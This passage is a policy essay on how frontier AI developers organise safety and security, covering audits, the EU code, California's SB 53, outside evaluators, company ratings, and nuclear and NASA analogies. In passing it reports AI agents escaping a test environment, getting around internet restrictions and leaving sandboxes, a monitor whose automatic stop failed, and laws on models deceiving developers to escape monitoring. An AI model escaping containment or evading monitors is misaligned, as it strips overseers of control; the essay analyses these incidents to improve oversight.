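An auditor's access also determines what they can conclude. Policies and organisation charts show what the company intends to do. Written procedures and system documents let an auditor judge whether a control is well designed. Interviews and incident records show whether staff follow it. To test a technical control, an auditor usually needs logs, settings or code. If the company refuses access, Gomez and colleagues advise the auditor to offer only "limited assurance" and explain what is missing.

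Time limits, logged sessions and secure rooms can reduce the danger of giving auditors access, as they do with outside evaluators. In 2025 OpenAI gave Apollo Research limited, temporary access to the private reasoning of two models so it could look for signs of scheming. An audit of weight security may need material less sensitive than this, because an auditor can use permissions and transfer logs to learn who can copy the weights, without handling the weights.

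### The European code

The European Union's AI Act is binding law. Companies can comply with its rules for general-purpose AI models by following the voluntary Code of Practice, or they can prove compliance by other means, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The rules took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to demand information, inspect models and order recalls were due to follow on 2 August 2026.

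The code's chapter on safety and security covers only the most advanced models. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, companies that sign must provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for their models and physical infrastructure throughout a model's life. A developer therefore cannot leave the weights exposed during training and secure them just before launch. The requirement is meant to prevent unauthorised release, access and theft, and the chapter also covers insider threats.

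"Adequate" leaves a lot to judgment, but the opening principles of the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) narrow it somewhat. Signatories accept that they will often need measures that are at least state of the art. They may use less advanced measures if these can conclusively rule out systemic risk, the code's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models.

According to Gomez and colleagues, the code's eighth commitment requires a company to define, assign and document responsibility for assessing how well it identifies and controls systemic risk, and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The law firm BCLP similarly describes a clear allocation of responsibility for oversight and assurance, with senior management exercising oversight "where appropriate".

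A company could meet this commitment with an internal audit unit, but it may choose another way. The commitment, as described, does not require an independent security department. A CISO could report to the executive in charge of products as long as someone else assessed the company's risk management and informed the board.

Signatories must also send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market, and must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Weight theft would presumably count as such a breach.

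CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the chapter might also shape expectations outside Europe. This is plausible because a developer is unlikely to keep separate safeguards for its European customers.

### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, making the state the first to pass a law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law is binding, and its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text.

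Each of these companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. Three of them bear directly on how it organises safety and security:

- cybersecurity practices that keep both insiders and outsiders from altering or moving "unreleased model weights" without permission
- "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes"
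- catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight

The law requires a company to describe its security and governance and then follow that description. These provisions do not set a minimum security level or require an independent security function. A company could satisfy them with a framework in which the CISO reports to the head of products and has no power to delay a launch. The Act also does not define "unreleased". The term presumably covers a model that customers can use only through the company's servers, since the weights remain unreleased.

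The duty to comply still gives security staff some leverage. If a company has published a rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights, an executive who waives it before a launch may be breaking the law. The company can change the rule instead, but it must publish any material change and the reason for it within 30 days. A company can therefore still lower its security standard to meet a deadline, but the law makes it much riskier to do so quietly.

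Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with the framework, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. They may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed, where possible, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could later use that version to compare what the company knew with what it published.

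The reporting rules count unauthorised access to the weights, or their removal, as a "critical safety incident" only if death or bodily injury results. If a foreign state stole a company's best model and nobody had yet been hurt, the company might not have to report the theft under this provision. By the time anyone could connect an injury to the stolen model, a warning would be of little use.

It is also unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face would qualify. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody has reported either. Another provision covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to produce that behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exception might not apply, but the deception would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

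When an incident qualifies, the developer has 15 days to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to inform a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. These summaries are useful because a company's most dangerous model may be one it has not released.

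The law also protects whistleblowers who report AI safety violations, and an analysis by the California Legislature describes this protection as "enhanced." Their reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, which may encourage employees who fear exposure to come forward. Because the law concentrates on catastrophic risk, it may protect a security engineer who reports a danger from stolen weights more clearly than one who complains about poorly protected office files.

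### New York, Illinois and the White House accord

New York was still considering its RAISE Act when California enacted SB 53. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like SB 53, relies mainly on developers' written safety plans and incident reports. This makes developers' internal arrangements easier to see but does not make the security team independent.

Illinois' SB 315 concerns annual audits. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require a yearly audit. How much an audit adds depends on what the auditor may examine. Weak security can pass a review limited to procedure, like Anthropic's yearly one, but an auditor who can test access controls and interview staff may discover that a procedure does not work. Even then, a yearly audit is only a periodic check and may not make the company's security team more independent.

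President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Auditors and directors are both separate from a company's management, so the accord comes closer to an independent check than California's SB 53 does. But the accord is voluntary, and a company that ignored it would face no legal penalty. If a company wrote the same promises into the framework it publishes under SB 53, it would have to keep them or openly change them.

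### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's arrangement with METR has started. OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors in November, but they may not all have begun work.

These evaluators can examine some parts of security, such as OpenAI's source code and monitoring systems, but OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. Neither company has announced that evaluators will check who can copy its weights, whether its offices are secure, or how well it would resist a foreign intelligence service.

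In the three-lines model, these evaluators are outside assurance providers and complement internal audit. Schuett argued that outsiders cannot replace internal audit because they may lack context, the company may withhold sensitive information, and they usually see the company for only a short time. Giving evaluators a desk and a company laptop largely addresses the lack of context but helps less with the other two problems. Anthropic still withholds its model designs, and Apollo's first stay at OpenAI lasts four months.

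Schuett noted that METR does not consider itself an auditor. It chooses research questions about dangerous AI behaviour, whereas an internal auditor follows a board-approved plan and later checks whether managers have fixed the problems. A developer could have excellent embedded evaluators and still have nobody who regularly checks for faulty door locks, old passwords and forgotten copies of weights.

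### What outside ratings measure

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary AI commitments to the White House, including one to protect unreleased model weights. Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) scored all 16 companies.

The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company received a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, gave enough evidence that it had kept that part of its promise. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

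Three of the indicators concern weight security. The table leaves out Palantir, a data-analysis company, because the paper gives two different scores for it.

| Indicator | Companies that received the point |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity practices for weights | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| A programme to detect insider threats | Anthropic |
| Access to weights only for staff who need it | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

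The paper's average score for weight security is 17 percent in the abstract but 22.9 percent in the results section. The difference comes from Palantir, which is listed in the text among eleven companies with no points but has all three possible points in the score tables. The companies earned 11 of a possible 48 points (23 percent) if Palantir's three are counted, and 8 (17 percent) if they are not. The lower figure fits the text better, since Wang and colleagues also write that no company received full marks.

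Both figures measure what companies had published by the end of 2024. Anthropic received no point for limiting access because its policy described tools for managing access but did not specifically say that they restricted access to weights. OpenAI received no point for detecting insider threats, although by early 2024 it had advertised for someone to investigate them. Some of the 16 companies mostly do not develop models, so the promise to protect weights made little sense for them, and their zeros lower the average.

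A high score can also mislead. OpenAI had the highest overall score, 83 percent, and received the points for protecting weights and limiting access to them. In 2026 outsiders got into its internal systems, and its own agents escaped from a test environment. The scoring method would not have detected the weaknesses behind these events. The events do not prove the score wrong, because they happened after the scoring and did not involve stolen weights.

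A rating based on published documents can favor the company with weaker access controls. Suppose Company A publishes a statement that only staff who need the weights can access them, but 300 employees still have old permissions that nobody removed. Company B publishes nothing and has given access to twelve people, each of whom needs a colleague's approval. Company A would score higher. To discover the mistake, someone would have to compare each company's list of permissions with its employees' current jobs and then try to copy a file without approval.

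The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more than weight security. A panel of experts gives each company letter grades for its safety practices. Experts can notice weaknesses that a yes-or-no indicator misses, but where they rely on public documents and companies' own answers, they cannot establish whether a control works either.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state exactly what a company must do and what evidence would prove it has done so. They also accept that publishing every detail of a company's defences would help attackers. Auditors can partly solve this problem by testing the controls in private and publishing their conclusion, the test date and any limits on their access.

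## Whether safety and security should be one function or two

An auditor can report that a test environment has no owner, but the company's leaders have to assign one. A developer can arrange the work in four main ways. It can put one executive over both safety and security, have separate heads who make shared decisions in a committee, place the safety team inside research, or place the security team inside product or infrastructure engineering. Companies can also mix these designs. At OpenAI, one executive runs both safety and research, while the head of product development leads an initiative to secure internal systems.

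### The four designs compared

| | One executive over both | Separate heads and a committee | Safety inside research | Security inside product or infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of coordination | Fast, because one person can settle a dispute | Slow, unless the committee has staff on call | Fast with the people who build models, slow with security | Fast with the engineers who make repairs, slow with safety |
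| Expertise | The executive probably knows one field much better | Each head can be a specialist | Strong on new models, weak on intruders | Strong on systems, weak on model behaviour |
| Budget | An emergency in one field can drain the other | Each field has its own money, but shared work may have no funder | Competes with training for chips and researchers | Competes with new features for engineers |
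| Conflict of interest | Low if the executive has no launch targets | Low if neither head has launch targets | One manager builds the model and judges it | One manager promises the launch and schedules the repairs |
| A warning's route to the board | One route, which the executive can close | Two routes | Through the head of research | Through the head of product or engineering |

These entries are inferences from who reports to whom, not measurements.

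Suppose ten days before a launch, an engineer finds that agents in a test environment can reach a server holding model weights. Blocking that access would take three days and interrupt the last safety tests.

A single executive in charge of safety and security could hear from both teams in one meeting and move the remaining tests to another system that afternoon. If that executive decided to leave the route open, though, both teams' objections would probably go no further. Separate heads would take longer to agree, since one would want to close the route at once and the other to finish the tests. A weekly committee would also be little help with an urgent problem between meetings. But with separate heads, the chief executive would hear two opinions, and either head could take the matter to the board.

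Safety staff in the research group probably know the model well enough to say how likely its agents are to use the route. But their manager also wants the model finished, and the engineer who found the problem may not think to call them. Security staff in product engineering may work beside that engineer and could start closing the route within the hour, but their manager has promised customers a launch.

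### The case for joining them

The best argument for a single function is that containing AI agents depends on both safety and security. According to OpenAI, the Hugging Face attack involved both misaligned models and vulnerable shared infrastructure. A company deciding where to spend its next million dollars has to compare better training with better infrastructure, but neither a head of safety nor a CISO can move money between the two.

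OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) lists four layers of protection: model alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. When one layer is weak, protection depends more on the others. If different teams own the layers, each team may relax its own layer because it trusts the others, with no one checking the overall protection.

The September escape at OpenAI shows how protection can fail between detecting a problem and stopping it. The monitoring system detected a model getting around its internet restriction, but the automatic stop did not work, so training continued until people intervened, according to Vesti.bg's *Трябва ли да имаме "култура на разумна параноя" за AI*, a Bulgarian news report. It is unclear who was responsible for the monitor and the stop. If two different teams were, each could have tested its own part successfully without anyone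 testing whether an alert ended a training run.

The same report covers a public post by Джо Даро (Bulgarian spelling, roughly Joe Daro), an OpenAI employee who works on cybersecurity for AI agents. He described the preceding months as hell because agents had become more capable and harder to control. He had dealt with agents that left their sandboxes, reached the internet and interacted with outside systems in unexpected ways, and he missed his sister's wedding while handling incidents. The Japanese news site Gigazine also reported the post, in which he called for closing the gap between cybersecurity and AI safety.

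Vesti.bg reports that his remedy is for every company preparing for the coming risks to adopt a culture of reasonable paranoia. He has led several security teams and believes that an organisation's culture does more than anything else to protect it. Safety and security departments could share that culture under separate heads, but a night-shift engineer would still need to know whether they may stop someone else's training run. This is one employee's account, from the security side, but he has first-hand knowledge of the incidents. The missed wedding suggests that OpenAI had few people who could do his job, and reorganising would not fix that shortage.

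Safety and security staff can already work together across departments. At Black Hat, a security conference, Eric Wallace from OpenAI's alignment and safety research and Michael Dalton from its security and infrastructure staff jointly explained the Hugging Face attack. Arent, who attended, recorded that the investigation covered more than 7 billion agent trajectories, or step-by-step records of what agents did, and used over 3 million hours of processor time. People cannot read that many records, so investigators need software to pick out the important ones, as well as security staff who can recognise an intrusion. The talk is good evidence that such investigations need both kinds of expertise, but it also weakens the case for a merger because the speakers came from different parts of the company.

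### The case for keeping them apart

Security and safety require different skills, and someone who is good at investigating network intrusions may not know how to test whether a model is deceiving its overseers. The two fields also face different opponents. Security teams defend against foreign intelligence services, which can bribe an employee, wait a year and target the least secure building. Safety teams deal with customers who try to get past a model's filters to misuse it, and with misaligned models, which may not need to break in because the company has already given them access.

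These differences affect how each field measures risk. *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (INSAG-24, 2010), a report by an expert group at the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes the same difficulty in the nuclear industry. Safety analysts there often estimate the probability of an accident. Security analysts usually rely more on expert judgment, because it is hard to put a probability on a deliberate attack. OpenAI can measure how often Astra refuses a forbidden request, but nobody can measure how often a state will try to steal its weights. An executive with one budget for both would have to compare a measured refusal rate with a hypothetical theft, and may give more money to whichever risk looks better supported.

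The most serious objection to merging safety and security is that one manager could then silence both teams. A chief executive who wanted to ignore a danger that both teams had noticed would need only that manager's agreement, instead of having to persuade or overrule two independent heads, either of whom might tell the directors.

Having separate heads of safety and security offers little protection if both report to someone who is responsible for the launch. The New York Times reported that when employees warned OpenAI executives about monitoring, the executives replied that tests had to move quickly to meet the release date. Splitting or merging the departments below those executives would not have changed their reply. Whether safety and security are one function or two therefore matters less than whether the people in charge of them also have launch targets.

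### Nuclear power

Nuclear plants have long had separate specialists for accidents and for attacks, and a measure that helps one group can hinder the other. The 2010 IAEA report gives the example of barriers that delay intruders but can also keep a fire crew from reaching a fire or workers from getting out.

Operators of US nuclear plants must look for such conflicts before they make a change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 73.58) require an operator to assess and manage possible harm to both safety and security before it alters the plant, its condition or its security. This covers new procedures, maintenance and access restrictions as well as construction. An operator that finds a conflict must tell the appropriate staff and compensate for the problem, according to the text reproduced by FindLaw. The Commission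 adopted the requirement in March 2009 as part of its *Power Reactor Security Requirements*, which also made permanent many measures it had ordered after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

For example, electricians may want to cut the power to part of a plant for maintenance. If that would also turn off surveillance equipment, the plant needs another security measure, such as an extra guard, until the power returns.

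OpenAI made a comparable change when it switched off its models' usual safeguards for the cybersecurity tests in July 2026. Under a rule like 73.58, the staff proposing this would first have had to assess how it would affect security and tell the people responsible for the sandbox. They would then have had to compensate, perhaps by running the chain-of-thought monitors that were missing from those tests. A developer could adopt such a rule without moving anyone to another department, because the rule governs changes and lets the company decide who reports to whom.

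The 2010 report also recommended "a single, unified management structure" with ultimate responsibility for both fields at each site, and a single chain of command in an emergency. But it kept the professions separate. Specialists would have their own rules on secrecy, and the report noted that security staff often come from the police or the military. It also recommended joint exercises, in which mock attackers might enter a plant and try to cause an accident. Brockman has advised companies in general to rehearse AI-driven attacks with their teams. At an AI developer, a joint exercise could involve an agent escaping from a test while copying weights, requiring safety and security staff to respond together.

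Nuclear regulators have tried both designs. Many countries see advantages in a single regulator for safety and security, while others coordinate separate ones. In April 2017, seven years after INSAG-24, the members of WENRA, an association of western European nuclear regulators, created a task force of experts from both fields to identify conflicts and areas for cooperation (WENRA, *Interfaces between nuclear safety and nuclear security*). The IAEA's advisory groups on safety and security did not publish the first report in their joint series until 2023 (IAEA, 2023). This pace may suit reactors, which run for decades, but an AI developer may replace its most capable model several times before a committee like WENRA's finishes its report.

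The nuclear case for a single manager also depends on a strong regulator. A plant manager who ignores both safety and security staff must still satisfy a regulator that licenses the plant, inspects it and can enforce its rules. The state also typically defines the "design basis threat", the attack that a plant must be able to withstand. AI developers mostly define their own threats and do not need a comparable operating licence, although the European Commission has some powers over them. The IAEA's *Regulatory Oversight of the Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2024) could draw on established requirements and regulators' practices, but AI regulators have no comparable body of experience. In June 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* proposed moving away from prescriptive rules on physical security. AI developers have not yet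 agreed on detailed standards that could be relaxed in this way.

Safety and security have more in common at a nuclear plant than at an AI developer. Both mainly aim to prevent a large release of radioactive material, whether caused by accident or sabotage, and theft is not a major concern at most power plants. At an AI developer, theft of the weights is a disaster in itself, and it can happen while the model behaves perfectly. The argument for managing safety and security together is therefore weaker for protecting the weights than for containing agents, where both aim to prevent the same event.

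World Nuclear News' *INSAG highlights links between safety and security* quotes Anita Nilsson, a security specialist at Chatham House, who says INSAG-24's insights remain valid even though much has happened since. But those insights are the judgments of experienced people, and do not come from comparing plants that manage safety and security jointly with plants that manage them separately.

### Spaceflight after Columbia

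The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is better evidence about deadlines. The shuttle broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven, after foam from the fuel tank damaged its left wing at launch. During the flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam. Managers were under pressure to meet a date for the International Space Station, and the shuttle programme paid for much of the safety work that was supposed to check it.

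The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical standards and alone could waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost, so a programme manager who wanted an exception would have to ask someone who gained nothing from an early launch.

NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer. From 2006 it spread the work across its field centres. Engineers there could take a disagreement up their own chain of command instead of through the programme manager, and safety staff had a separate chain.

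The new system was soon tested. In June 2006, Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, both recorded a "no go" for the next shuttle launch because more foam might break off. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not fight the decision, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and Discovery returned safely. One successful flight does not prove that Griffin was right, but he knew about both objections before he decided and had to take responsibility publicly for overruling them. During Columbia's final flight, the engineers' concerns had not reached NASA's leadership nearly as forcefully.

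The Columbia board examined the relationship between safety engineers and programme managers, not between safety and security, so its findings count against putting AI safety under research or security under product but do not show whether the two should be led by the same person. NASA's method also works best with settled standards. An engineer can refuse to waive a limit on how much foam may come off a tank, but AI developers have no agreed limit on how often an agent may try to escape. A developer could start with rules it already has, such as two-person approval for copying weights, and give the power to waive them to someone who is not responsible for a launch.

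### What studies of CISOs show

Researchers studying whether a CISO's reporting line matters in ordinary companies have mostly compared CISOs who report to the chief information officer (the head of IT) with those who report to someone else. That comparison is most like the choice between putting security inside infrastructure engineering and keeping it outside.

The best-known figures come from a survey of more than 9,000 executives by the accounting firm PwC, which Bob Bragdon of CSO magazine discussed in 2014. Companies whose CISO reported to the chief information officer had 14 percent more downtime from security incidents and 46 percent higher financial losses than those whose CISO reported to the chief executive. The executives reported their own companies' losses, which many could only estimate. A chief executive who wants the CISO as a direct report may also spend more on security,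 so the reporting line may not have caused the difference.

A more careful 2018 study by Steinbart, Raschke and colleagues found that internal auditors and security staff had better relationships where the CISO reported independently of the IT department. Better relationships were associated with more detected security incidents and more reported weaknesses in controls. The higher numbers probably reflect better detection, but the study shows only associations, and more troubled companies may also audit more.

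This problem affects most research on breaches. Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues (2016) found that listed US companies whose boards had a technology committee were more likely to report a breach. The association came mainly from recently formed committees and weakened as committees became established. A new committee may uncover existing breaches, or a company may create one because it expects trouble. In either case, the association is not a reason for directors to stay out of security.

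Together, these studies modestly support keeping the CISO out of the department whose systems the CISO must criticise. They cannot settle how an AI developer should protect its weights. The companies studied mostly suffered common, survivable incidents, such as thefts of customer records, so the findings provide little evidence about a rare theft by a state. The studies also did not examine security teams that have to contain the company's own AI agents.

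### Joint work under separate heads

The comparisons favour combining containment work while keeping two senior people who can object. Safety and security staff could run test environments as one team, with a shared budget and one person in command during an incident. The head of safety and the CISO would remain separate posts, and neither would report to an executive with launch targets. This would cost more than a committee because the shared team would need its own staff at all hours.

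Another option is to let either head stop a dangerous test but require both to sign before it restarts. At OpenAI, this rule would have required someone from safety to approve the restart of 7 July 2026. It might not have prevented the attack, since that person could have signed anyway. The rule would also cause deadlocks. The company could limit these by letting the chief executive decide after a fixed time, provided that the board received both heads' reasons in writing.

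A small developer may not be able to find or afford two such people. It would probably do better with one executive in charge of both safety and security, as long as the deputy for each can speak to the directors without the executive present.

Under either arrangement, the board needs directors who can understand both safety and security warnings. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already covers both fields, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined it in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he hoped to provide expertise, and that he did not believe the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A director with those views is likely to take a safety warning seriously. To assess a CISO's warning about the weights, a board also needs a director whose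 knowledge of intelligence services is as deep as Christiano's knowledge of models.
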